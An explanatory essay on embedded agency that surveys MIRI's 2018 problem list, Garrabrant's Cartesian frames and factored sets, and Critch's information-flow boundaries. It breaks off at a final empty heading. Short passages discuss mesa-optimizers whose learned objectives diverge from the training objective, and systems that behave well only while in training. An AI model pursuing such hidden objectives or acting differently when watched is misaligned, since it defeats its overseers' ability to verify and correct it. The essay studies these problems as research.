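# What the 2018 embedded agency problem list left out

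## The four problems on the 2018 list, and what counts as missing from it

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of some outcome, such as a person, an animal or perhaps a computer program. Most mathematical theories of rational choice place the agent outside its surroundings, much as a player sits outside a video game. Researchers in embedded agency study how much of those theories still holds when the agent is inside. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, gave the standard account in MIRI's 2018 series *Embedded Agency*. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry of the same name calls the series the canonical explanation of the idea, though not a fully formalized research agenda.

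Demski and Garrabrant reworked an earlier MIRI agenda and sorted the puzzles into four subproblems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Five questions that later became central have no clear place on that list: where an agent ends and its environment begins, how anyone can tell whether a trained system has goals, how low-level detail turns into concepts such as "chair", what happens when several agents interact, and what structure training builds inside a system. Whether these are real omissions depends on what the text contains and on which version one reads.

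### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agents*, the opening post of Demski and Garrabrant's series, introduces two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect his brain. Alexei is a dualistic agent, an idealized agent that is outside its environment and connected to it only by fixed inputs and outputs.

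Emmy is an embedded agent acting in the real world. She is part of that world, smaller than it, and made of the same material.

Theorists understand Alexei fairly well, thanks to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model, AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program that is *n* bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−n</sup>, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI drops the programs that conflict with what it has seen so far. For each available action, it then calculates the weighted average of the total reward it would get if it kept choosing well afterward, and it takes the action with the highest average. Under some assumptions, this procedure does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is not computable, meaning that no program can run it, so none of the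 environments it considers could contain it.

Emmy's situation differs from AIXI's in four ways: she has no clean input and output channels, she is smaller than the world she has to model, she can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these complications as separate. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy might contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which outputs are hers. They still use the four complications to inspire the four subproblems.

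### One example of each subproblem

The decision theory problem on this list is what it means to choose when the choice is itself a fact about the world. Alexei can feed each possible action into the game and compare the results, but Emmy will take only one action, and if she understands herself well enough, she can work out beforehand which one.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent could prove the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0", it would take the $5. That would make "the agent takes the $10" false, and in ordinary logic a conditional with a false first half is true. So a proof of the sentence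 would make the sentence true. The agent can prove this too, and by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" can also prove the sentence. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Giving such an agent some doubt about its own hardware does not solve the problem. The agent might almost always turn left, and turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. It will then correctly conclude that turning right is correlated with being broken. If it turns left only for that reason, its reasoning is flawed.

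The problem of embedded world-models is how to hold useful beliefs about a world too big to fit in one's head. A textbook Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and shifts weight among them as observations come in. Even if the true world is missing from the list, the reasoner's predictions will never fall more than 10 bits behind those of a hypothesis that started with weight 1/1024, over any run of observations. But other guarantees fail. The reasoner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may get causes wrong. More memory also wouldn't solve the problem that the model is part of the world it describes. For example, no one can draw an accurate map of an unfinished road if the builders will look at the map and build so as to prove it wrong.

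Readers disputed whether any general theory could help here. In a comment on the forum post *Embedded World-Models*, one objected that theories of ideal reasoning recommend finding and following the best of all the strategies an agent could actually run, although no agent can run that search. A strong chess player, on this view, is not even approximately consulting every chess player in the world and weighting their advice. Another reader answered that searching the whole game tree is also impossible, yet searching a few moves ahead and scoring the positions is a decent way to play. This answer shows that an impossible ideal can suggest a good program, but it doesn't explain why one shortcut works better than another, which was the objector's complaint. Both readers were arguing about how an agent ought to think, which is also the subject of most of the text.

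Robust delegation is the problem an agent faces when it builds a more capable successor and wants the successor to serve its goals. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* illustrates the problem from the successor's side, using the example of an adult trying to help a toddler get what it wants. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or it may want things that make sense only within its own muddled picture of the world. An adult who chooses the questions cleverly can make it seem to want almost anything. A much smarter machine might be in the adult's position with respect to people. Embedded agents face the problem even if they never build anything, because an agent's future self is, for this purpose, part of the environment that it has to trust.

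Subsystem alignment concerns the agent's own parts. An agent that builds houses may assign the stairs to a subsystem, and a subsystem that optimizes only the stairs may spoil the house. Designers can perhaps avoid this when they write each part by hand. It is harder to avoid when a search through many candidate programs finds one that itself searches for ways to score well on some objective. MIRI's site now calls the outer search the base optimizer and the program it finds a mesa-optimizer. If the base optimizer selects for making pizza, the mesa-optimizer may end up with kneading dough as its objective.

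### A card game and four terms

The decision-theory part of the text also contains a card game that can be used to define four terms later work relies on. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal odds, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars, and Bob's own penalties are set so that he does best by giving his honest opinion. He reasons well about Alice, but he is in the next room and cannot see her face.

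A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every situation it can observe. A utility function scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Alice's is the negative of the amount of money she loses. Of the three policies worth comparing, the first and third come from the text, and the second mixes them.

| Alice's policy | Bob's stated probability | Alice's average loss | Information about the card that reaches Bob |
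|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the card | Always 1/2 | 25 cents | 0 bits |
| Show a low card half the time | 0 if she shows it, otherwise 2/3 | 33 cents | 0.31 bits |
| Always show a low card | 0 if she shows it, otherwise 1 | 50 cents | 1 bit |

The last column gives the mutual information between the card and what Bob sees, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is enough to settle a fair coin toss or a fair draw between High and Low.

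Under the middle policy, the card and Bob's number are correlated. If Bob says 2/3, the card is probably high. But if an onlooker already knows whether Alice showed the card, hearing Bob's number gives them no more information about the card, because Bob based his number only on that same fact. The card and the number are conditionally independent given what Alice showed. In general, two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning either one gives you no more information about the other.

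If Alice holds a low card, she loses nothing by showing it, which is the best result she could get. But always showing low cards is the worst policy in the table, because not showing a card then reveals that it is high. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed and the text discusses at some length, recommends the action she would have committed to before she looked at her card.

### What stood in the text in 2018

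MIRI dates the first release to 2018 and a lightly rewritten paper version to early 2019, and says Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated all versions in August 2020. The web pages now at the 2018 addresses therefore carry later wording. For example, they use "mesa-optimizer", a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), as first published on 6 November 2018, described the same problem using the terms "inner optimizers" and "optimization daemons".

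Self-reference was very likely missing only from the first days of the series. An edit note on *Embedded World-Models* records fifteen slides added on Saturday 10 November 2018, about a week after the post went up. A comment below the post describes an update on self-reference and the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns players who try to predict one another, and the paper version of early 2019 already has a full section on both. The road map that its builders set out to disprove therefore dates, in all likelihood, from November 2018. Self-reference is easy to mistake for part of the 2020 revision because MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announces new discussions of closely related topics, including reflective oracles and logical uncertainty.

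Most of what was added in 2020 is fuller explanation. Newcomblike problems, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice, went from a few sentences to their own section. Forced exploration, in which an agent occasionally tries a random action to learn its effects, was expanded in the same way.

Goodhart's law also got much more space. This is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about once it is optimized, and the new material works through one partial remedy, the quantilizer. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *f* of a trusted range of actions, instead of taking the action that scores best. If the measure is off by at most *c* on average across that range, the agent overestimates the value of its pick by at most *c*/*f* on average. For example, if *c* is 0.01 and *f* is 0.1, the limit is 0.1. Lowering *f* yields apparently better actions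 but increases the risk. Demski and Garrabrant leave open where the trusted range should come from.

One addition, a passage on systems that behave well in training only because they are in training, does bear on the later question about goals.

### The nearest passages to the five later questions

There are three ways a list of research problems can leave out a question that was raised later. The question is absent if no passage poses or names it. It is named but not developed if a passage poses or names it but gives no definition or argument that would get anyone far toward an answer. It is developed only from the agent's point of view if Demski and Garrabrant worked out how an agent should think about it but left open how an outside observer could settle it.

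| Later question | Nearest passages | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an agent end? | The boundary around "yourself"; the universe with a hole for the agent | Named but not developed |
| Does a trained system have goals? | Transparency; mesa-optimizers; the toddler | Named but not developed |
| How does detail become concepts? | High-level and multi-level models; ontological crises | Developed only from the agent's own point of view |
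| How do several agents interact? | The card game; the grain of truth problem; extortion and coordination as named problems | Developed only from the agent's own point of view |
| What structure does training produce? | Search as finding things one does not understand | Named for mesa-optimizers, otherwise absent |

"Embedded Agency" raises the boundary question early, with two copies of Emmy that have had the same experiences and run the same code. It says that whether one of them should act as though she controlled both depends on how one draws "the boundary around 'yourself'", then moves on. The remark was probably in the first version, since the known changes to the decision-theory part concern other passages.

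"Embedded Agency" makes a stronger statement after the five-and-ten problem, in a passage that was in the paper by early 2019. It says that anyone who states a decision problem and then tries out different agents in it has already carved the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, and that this carving "is most of the work". Oddly, the paper then gives the task no section. It uses the point in an argument about counterfactuals and does not return to how the carving should be done.

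The obvious candidate for coverage of goals is transparency, but it is a single entry in a list of subsystem problems and is otherwise mentioned only in a passing wish that world-models consist of understandable parts. Mesa-optimizers get an extended discussion and a loose definition, which counts as optimization any algorithm "which can be naturally interpreted" as doing significant computational work to find something that scores highly. A strict reader could count that as development, but MIRI's text doesn't specify what makes an interpretation natural, so someone studying a trained network would not know what to measure. The example of a toddler who can seem to want almost anything shows how hard it can be to identify goals, but it is presented as a difficulty for a helper who has to decide what to do.

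The 2020 passage shows the gap more clearly. Suppose we want a program that only ever prints 1, and printing 0 would be a catastrophe. We could easily check for this by reading the code, so the example assumes that nobody can understand code. Some programs of length *L* print 1 for a long time and then print 0. The longest such delay, written BB(*L*), is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. To be certain from its output alone that a program is safe, we would have to watch it for BB(*L*) steps. Averaging over all programs of that length does not help much, because there are only exponentially many of them, and BB(*L*) divided by an exponential still outgrows every computable function. This is a convincing case against relying on tests alone. It also implies that a great deal depends on looking inside the system, which the example rules out by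 assumption.

"Embedded Agency" treats concepts more fully. An agent smaller than its world has to think in terms of high-level objects such as tables and chairs. The paper describes an agent that carries several models of the same world at different levels of accuracy, mostly using those that need little computation and switching to more demanding ones as needed. The models won't match exactly and may contradict one another. Sometimes a better model doesn't include the thing the agent values, which the paper calls an ontological crisis. A dualistic agent could have one too, so embeddedness doesn't fully account for the problem. The paper also observes that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, and that this may be why values survive a revolution in physics.

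All of this concerns an agent that already has its high-level concepts and must manage them. The text does not address where the concepts come from, or whether another observer of the same world would arrive at the same ones. A reader of *Embedded World-Models* came closer to these questions by suggesting that one model might group people into families, another into organizations and a third into ideologies, and that none of these is a higher level than the others.

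"Embedded Agency" discusses other agents more often than its four headings suggest. Its list of problems for decision theory includes reasoning about other agents, extortion and coordination, though it doesn't discuss the last two in any detail. The section on self-reference covers other agents more fully. If two players of rock-paper-scissors are both trying to win, and each can predict the other better than chance, a paradox results. Game theory avoids this by having each player choose every move with probability one third, but this amounts to telling the players what their world is like. The grain of truth problem is to find players who can learn this instead, which requires each to start out giving some probability to the way the other really plays.

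Reflective oracles, which other MIRI-linked researchers had proposed in 2015, solve this with an imaginary device. It answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device, and it answers at random wherever a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with this device can reason about each other as ordinary parts of the environment, but this requires unlimited computing power.

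That is real development, and there would be much less of it without the November 2018 slides. But all of it concerns what a single player should believe or do. Even in the card game, the advice is for Alice. It doesn't cover whether a group of agents would settle into cooperation, or when a group counts as an agent in its own right.

On training, Demski and Garrabrant admit that the only way they know to do optimization, even in theory, looks like "finding a bunch of stuff that I don't understand" and checking whether it achieves the goal. They offer one argument about what such a search will find. A mesa-optimizer's objective must serve the base objective at least on the cases the search has checked, or the search would not have selected it. It must also be easier to pursue than the base objective, since there is no point in running the same search twice. So it will tend to resemble a good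 rule of thumb, close to the base objective in familiar cases but different from it in general. Their example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced organisms that want many other things.

The argument is plausible and very general. It applies to evolution, to training a neural network, and even to drawing programs at random and keeping the best one, so it does little to explain how any particular search shapes what it finds.

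## How Cartesian frames split a world into agent and environment

The 2018 series left open how to divide the universe into an agent and everything else. Garrabrant returned to this question in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first post of a series, and proposed treating the split as one of many ways of looking at the same world rather than as a basic feature of it.

We start with a set W of possible worlds, described at any level of detail. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a map from A × E to W that gives the world each pair of options produces. It can be written as a table, like the payoff table of a game but with worlds in the cells instead of payoffs. The frame doesn't specify what the agent wants or what it will do. Mathematicians call the same objects Chu spaces.

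Garrabrant's main example is an agent that knows the weather and decides whether to carry an umbrella. Its options are policies:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The table has eight cells but only four different worlds, because different policies can lead to the same result.

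### What the agent can control and observe

In this theory, a fact is a set of worlds. For example, "the agent has an umbrella" is the set of the two worlds with an umbrella. The agent can ensure a fact if some row of the table contains only worlds in that set, and can prevent it if some row contains none of them. The agent controls the fact if it can do both.

The table contains no sensors, so Garrabrant defined observing by what the agent can do with the information. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. For example, the option that matches "always carry" in rain and "never carry" in sun is "carry only in rain", which is in the table. The table also has the required option for every other pair, so the agent observes rain.

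| Fact | Ensure? | Prevent? | Control? | Observe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has an umbrella | Yes, always carry | Yes, never carry | Yes | No |
| The umbrella matches the weather | Yes, carry only in rain | Yes, carry only in sun | Yes | No |
| The agent stays dry | Yes, always carry | No, it may be sunny | No | No |
| It is raining | No | No | No | Yes |

An agent that has to decide without knowing the weather has only the first two options. It still controls whether it has an umbrella, but not whether the umbrella matches the weather, and it can no longer observe rain.

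No fact in the table is both controlled and observed, and Garrabrant proved that this holds for every frame with at least one environment option. Suppose an agent could both control and observe whether it has an umbrella. Because it controls the fact, it has one option that guarantees an umbrella and another that guarantees none. Because it observes the fact, it must have an option that matches the no-umbrella option if it has an umbrella and the umbrella option if it doesn't. With that option, it would have an umbrella exactly when it had none, which is impossible. The same argument works for any fact.

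In the talk slides *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) gives a quick test that follows from this. An agent observes a fact only if every column of the table lies entirely inside the fact or entirely outside it. Staying dry fails the test because the rain column contains both dry and wet results. Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent can observe a fact, since the agent that doesn't know the weather passes the test for rain but still can't observe it.

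These definitions sometimes depart from ordinary usage. Garrabrant adds a third column to the table, in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so the agent can't ensure any fact that is false in that world or prevent any fact that is true in it, and therefore controls nothing. Yet it counts as observing the meteor, because all of its options lead to the same world in that column. If we assume there will be no meteor, we delete the column and the agent regains control.

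In the 2018 text's card game, Alice looks at her card, but under the strict definition she does not observe it in a frame whose options are her policies and whose worlds include Bob's answer. To observe it, she would need a policy that works like "always show a low card" when the card is low and like "never show the card" when it is high. Bob would then state 0 for a low card and 1/2 for a high one. No policy achieves this, because Bob's answer about a hidden card depends on what she would have done with a low one. I think the strict definition gets this right, because if Alice took it as settled that her card is low, she would ignore how her policy hurts her when it is high.

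### Many frames for one world

The same four umbrella worlds can be arranged in other tables. A bystander's table has one row and four columns, so the bystander observes everything and controls nothing. If we merge the agent and the weather into one agent, the table has four rows and one column. That agent controls every fact that isn't settled in advance and observes none of them. Swapping the rows and columns of the original table makes the weather the agent. The weather then controls whether it rains, since it rains in every cell of one row and in no cell of the other.

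The definitions don't rule this out. The theory assumes that something can choose freely among options, and works out what follows. It lets us compare splits we already have, but it can't find the agent in a complete record of every atom in a room, or in the weights of a neural network. Such a record describes only what happened, which is a single cell of the table, and somebody has to supply the other cells.

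The main tool for this is the morphism, which lets the agent of one frame act in the environment of another. Suppose the first frame has agent options A and environment options E, and the second has agent options B and environment options F. A morphism from the first to the second consists of a function *g* from A to B and a function *h* from F to E. For every *a* in A and *f* in F, the pair *a* and *h*(*f*) in the first table must give the same world as the pair *g*(*a*) and *f* in the second.

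There is a morphism from the agent that doesn't know the weather to the one that does. It sends each option to the option of the same name. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the smaller table has no row to match "carry only in rain". Garrabrant interprets a morphism as a sign that the second agent is at least as strong as the first. An agent can be stronger because it has more options or because its environment has fewer.

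Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) use such comparisons to move between levels of description in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper written for philosophers. Suppose we care only about whether the agent gets wet. "Always carry" and "carry only in rain" then have identical rows, and so do the other two options. Deleting the duplicates leaves two rows, one where the agent stays dry whatever the weather and one where it gets wet if it rains. The agent that doesn't know the weather ends up with the same table. At this level, knowing the weather makes no difference, because carrying an umbrella on a sunny day doesn't affect whether the agent gets wet.

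The paper also covers agents that overlap. We can treat a corporation as one agent, or treat its sales department as an agent with the finance department in its environment. An agent that has committed to some of its options counts as a subagent of the agent it was before the commitment.

### Dividing objects and dividing states

In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant distinguished two ways of separating an agent from everything else. He was partly responding to the researcher Andrew Critch, who was writing a series that defines boundaries by the flow of information across them.

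A world of three light switches has eight possible states. A boundary, in the post's terms, partitions the objects, here into one switch inside and two outside (3 = 1 + 2). A frame factorizes the states, so each of the eight combines one of two inside states with one of four outside states (8 = 2 × 4). Requiring a factorization is stricter than the 2020 definition, which allowed several cells to contain the same world.

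Every boundary gives us a frame, but not every frame comes from a boundary. Treat the umbrella and the weather as two objects. We can identify each of the four worlds by answering two yes-or-no questions, and there are three pairs of questions that work:

- Does the agent have an umbrella, and is it raining?
- Does the agent have an umbrella, and does it match the weather?
- Is it raining, and does the umbrella match the weather?

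Only the first pair follows the line between the objects. Garrabrant prefers frames because the world isn't already divided into the right objects. A physical organism has a fairly clear edge, but a gene, an idea or an algorithm doesn't. No line drawn around atoms in one place will capture the code that the two copies of Emmy share, but a frame could treat what that code does as a single choice.

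Critch agreed with the distinction but objected to the terminology. Critch wanted "boundary" to include social boundaries, which are hard to express as a division of particles. Critch proposed "part" and "partition" for objects, and "factor" and "factorization" for states, instead of using four words for two ideas, and also suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations". Garrabrant accepted the point about "boundary" and planned to use the word for both kinds of division, but saw little benefit in renaming the frames and by then cared more about developing their successor.

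### Finite factored sets

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) introduced that successor. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one way of factorizing it. The factors are questions whose answers can occur in any combination, and each combination corresponds to exactly one member of the set. A finite factored set with two factors and a map to the possible worlds is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it doesn't record which factor is the agent.

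Garrabrant thought Cartesian frames mostly failed to capture time, and meant factored sets to do better. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that settles its answer. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor, and one comes before another if its history is only part of the other's. If the factors are the umbrella and the weather, the question of whether they match has both in its history, so the question of what the weather is comes before it.

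The central theorem is that two questions are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given the third under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. Data can therefore help us decide how to divide up a world. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and an agent that doesn't know the weather carries an umbrella on 70% of days. The umbrella matches the weather on 38% of days overall, but on 70% of rainy days and only 20% of days with an umbrella. The match is therefore not independent of the weather or the umbrella, so of the three pairs of questions, only umbrella and weather fit the data as independent factors.

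This goes further than the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for inferring causes, which starts from a list of variables that someone has already chosen. But if rain and umbrellas each had even odds, all three pairs would be independent and the data would not favor any of them, a case Garrabrant lists among the theory's obstacles. The number of possible factorizations also grows quickly, from 1,681 for a set of 8 worlds to more than 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> for a set of 24. In 2021 it was unclear whether a computer could always work out which questions must come before which. And even when the data favor one factorization, we can't tell from them which factor is the agent.

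By 2022 Garrabrant had also come to doubt the goal of finite factored sets. *Boundaries vs Frames* describes them as largely an attempt to discover the one true factorization of the world, and concludes that things won't be that simple. We may need several frames at once, with no single factorization underneath them. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) continues the mathematics and presents it as an alternative to causal graphs that can handle variables at different levels of abstraction, including variables that fully determine one another.

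### Related work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers in reinforcement learning have since reached a similar position without using Garrabrant's tables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a frame of reference, which includes choosing the agent's boundary. In a learning system built on a neural network, for instance, we could count the whole network and its random number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers. This choice can change quantities such as the best available policy.

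Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that several boundaries are possible, not that they are equally good. They themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. They don't define a frame mathematically, and they leave open how to choose one, which is also the main limitation of Cartesian frames.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian" for a different split, between a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. The software holds the memory, the permissions and the rules for when to stop, and the model can affect the world only through text the software can interpret. Small changes to the format of that text can change what the system does, or make the model seem less capable than it is.

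Garrabrant's definitions apply easily here, although the paper doesn't use his formalism. Suppose the model sends a request to delete a file, and the software may block it. If the agent is the model alone, the software is part of the environment, and the agent can't ensure that the file is deleted. If the agent is the model and the software together, it can. Anyone testing what "the agent" can do therefore has to specify which of the two they mean.

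## Boundaries as barriers to the flow of information

A Cartesian frame describes an agent's boundary in terms of the agent's options. Critch tried to locate the boundary using the information that passes between a system and its surroundings, and came to this idea through a problem in bargaining theory.

### Why bargaining needs a place to walk away to

Suppose two neighbors can earn $100 by working together and have to agree on how to split it. Bargaining theory can recommend a split only once we know what each of them will have if the talks fail. This pair of outcomes is called the disagreement point. In 1950, John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximizes the product of their gains over these fallbacks. If each neighbor can earn $20 alone, and each values every dollar equally, they get $50 each.

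Now suppose one neighbor can credibly threaten to wreck the other's workshop if there is no deal, which would reduce the other's fallback to nothing. The same formula then gives $60 to the neighbor who made the threat and $40 to the other, although the work still earns $100. Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953. Utility functions don't solve the problem, because the standard theory leaves their zero point and scale arbitrary, so we can't use them to determine which outcome counts as walking away.

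*«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) argues that a fallback is constant only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation. For many people, that protection comes from their home and the custom that others leave them alone there. To find the fallback in a new case, Critch suggests checking first whether a strong physical barrier already surrounds each party, then whether a custom protects a weaker one. If neither exists, we can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on.

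If nothing protects the fallback, the parties can bargain over it too. Vladimir Nesov, a reader of the post, described a series of such bargains, in which each failure to agree moves the parties further from trade and closer to conflict, and makes their boundaries tighter and less comfortable.

I find the argument convincing where both sides accept the same boundaries. It is weaker for wars, which Critch counts among the most important cases, because the parties are often fighting over where the boundary should be.

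Critch uses "boundary" to mean something like a membrane, a layer that separates a living system from its environment and that others can recognize too. Examples include skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall and a national border. Critch considers this almost the same concept as the edge of a Cartesian frame, but wanted it to also cover systems that don't act much like agents, such as a country with a divided government, and boundaries that bend or open over time.

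According to Critch, most formal descriptions of rational agents leave out the fact that living systems need and maintain boundaries. Critch made an exception for "isolated pockets of research on embedded agency", including Demski and Garrabrant's work. That exception is generous, since the 2018 text does little more than name the boundary question.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues had published dozens or even hundreds of papers on the boundaries of living systems. He said the same of researchers in autopoiesis, the study of how living things produce and maintain themselves. Critch acknowledged this work but replied that it had not adequately reached economics and game theory, the fields the post was about.

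### Measuring what crosses a boundary

Critch gave the formal definition later in the series, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. It divides the complete state of the world into four parts:

| Part | What it contains | Example for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Interior, V (for "viscera") | What the boundary encloses | Brain and other organs |
| Active boundary, A | Boundary features that the interior mainly controls | Movements and speech |
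| Passive boundary, P | Boundary features that the environment mainly controls | Light on the retina |
| Environment, E | Everything else | The room |

Together the four parts describe everything in the world without counting anything twice. They don't have to be separate regions of space. The world moves forward in steps, and each state depends only on the one before it.

Infiltration is the information that gets in without passing through the senses. For one step it is the mutual information

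I(V<sub>t+1</sub>, A<sub>t+1</sub> ; E<sub>t</sub> | V<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>, P<sub>t</sub>).

Suppose we already know the present state of the interior and of both parts of the boundary, and want to predict the interior and the active boundary at the next step. Infiltration is how much it would help to know the environment as well. Exfiltration is the mirror image,

I(P<sub>t+1</sub>, E<sub>t+1</sub> ; V<sub>t</sub> | A<sub>t</sub>, P<sub>t</sub>, E<sub>t</sub>),

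which is the information that gets out without passing through the system's actions. We can then average each quantity over time or take its highest value.

Suppose a cell holds one bit and its environment holds another. The bits are independent, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the boundary is empty for now. At the next step, the cell copies the environment's bit with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps its own.

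If the cell's bit is 0, it will change only if the environment's bit is 1 and the cell copies it. This has a probability of 0.05, so our uncertainty about whether the bit will change is 0.29 bits. If we also know the environment's bit, then half the time we are certain that nothing will change, and the other half there is a 10% chance of a change, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The average is 0.23 bits. Knowing the environment's bit therefore removes about 0.05 bits of uncertainty, and this is the infiltration. It is the same if the cell starts with a 1. If the cell copies with probability 0.5, infiltration rises to about 0.31 bits, and if it always copies, to 1 bit.

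If the cell instead copies from a sensor that records the environment's bit, it can learn just as much, one step later. But infiltration is zero, because anyone who knows what is on the sensor gains nothing from also knowing the environment. Similarly, a person who reads a letter takes in plenty of information with no infiltration, though an electrode in the brain would involve infiltration.

When infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, information crosses the boundary only through the channels for perception and action. Real boundaries leak, so Critch calls them approximate directed Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside independent of each other. "Directed" means that perception and action have separate channels.

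Garrabrant liked the approach but doubted that the boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since both sides or neither might control some features. Critch replied that one could measure how much each side controls a feature, using a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors, and assign the feature to the side with the larger share.

### What a barrier doesn't tell us

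Low leakage is not enough to make something an agent. One commenter on *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* pointed out that a rock has a fairly clear boundary and usually lasts longer than a living thing. Another replied that a hammer blow destroys the rock, while an injured person still exists and can recover.

Critch's definition also requires the interior and boundary to carry out together a decision-making process that keeps the arrangement going, which might exclude the rock. Critch represents this process by a decision rule, which predicts the next state of the interior and active boundary from the present interior and boundary alone. Such a rule can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. If a rule keeps describing the system well over some period, the boundary has stayed mostly intact and the system's own choices have not ruined it. The decisions don't have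 to be good or maximize anything.

This adds something to the 2018 list, but it is imprecise. The rule "stay as you are" describes an undisturbed rock very well, and Critch doesn't say how complicated a rule must be before it counts as making decisions.

The definition also separates crossing a boundary from violating it. Critch's example is two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Information gets in, but each cell opens up as part of its own decision rule, so neither violates the other's boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a shorter restatement of Critch's idea, drops this distinction and defines a boundary violation as any infiltration across a human's blanket. On that definition, a surgeon who operates on a consenting patient violates the patient's boundary. Critch's version avoids this result but requires knowing the patient's decision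 rule, which we can't learn just by measuring how much information crosses the boundary.

Infiltration also depends on which histories we include, because mutual information is relative to a probability distribution. If the environment's bit is 0 in every history we include, infiltration is zero even for a cell that always copies the bit.

One reader ran into this problem while planning to apply the measure to Lenia, a family of simulated worlds in which patterns glide around and keep their shape. If the histories contain only a glider in empty space, many ways of dividing the world have low infiltration because so little happens. To distinguish the glider, we need histories in which it meets obstacles or other patterns and survives, and somebody has to choose those histories. The reader suggested starting from the stable causes at work in that world, such as a gun that fires bullets in random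 directions, and intervening on them to test the pattern. This would make the choice less arbitrary, but we would need to know a lot about the world before we could find the agents in it.

### Can a blanket follow an agent that moves?

In 2023 Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets can't mark the boundaries of agents. We can represent the physical world as a causal graph, with one node for each place at each moment and arrows showing what influences what. A blanket in this graph is a fixed set of nodes that separates the inside from the outside. If an agent sits still, we can draw the blanket around the same place at every moment. We can also draw one for an agent that moves, if we know its path in advance.

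But suppose the agent goes left if it sees food on the left and goes right otherwise. A Markov blanket around both paths encloses much that isn't the agent, while a blanket around only one path will sometimes miss the agent completely. We can't choose the blanket after seeing which way the agent goes, because a blanket is a property of the graph before we learn any of the variables' values. Once we know every value, all the variables are trivially independent.

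We could avoid the problem by giving the agent its own node at each moment, wherever it is, but we would have to find the agent before we could build that graph.

John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes one part of the world conditionally independent of another, not just a set of nodes in a graph. It can even be a variable that we calculate from the state of the whole world. "The temperature and light at the surface of the agent's skin" is such a variable, and it still describes the agent's surface when the agent moves.

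Demski accepted this and withdrew the general claim. Wentworth then objected that the reply seems to require knowing where the agent is before we can know which variable forms the blanket. Demski disagreed, since we can know that conditions at the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

I think Demski is right about this, but Wentworth's worry applies to the search for agents. Someone who starts with only a record of physical events has no variable labeled "skin" and must find the right variable among an enormous number of possible functions of the record.

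The reply also has a drawback. In a causal graph, the arrows show which parts of the boundary carry influence inward and which carry it outward. If the blanket can be any function of the world's state, there may be no such arrows, and Critch needs inputs and outputs to talk about perception and action. This is less of a problem for Critch's own definition than the argument suggests, because that definition already treats the boundary as a function of the world's state and gets some direction of influence from the order of time. The discussion ended without settling whether that is enough to recover causal inputs and outputs.

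### Blankets in a model and borders in the world

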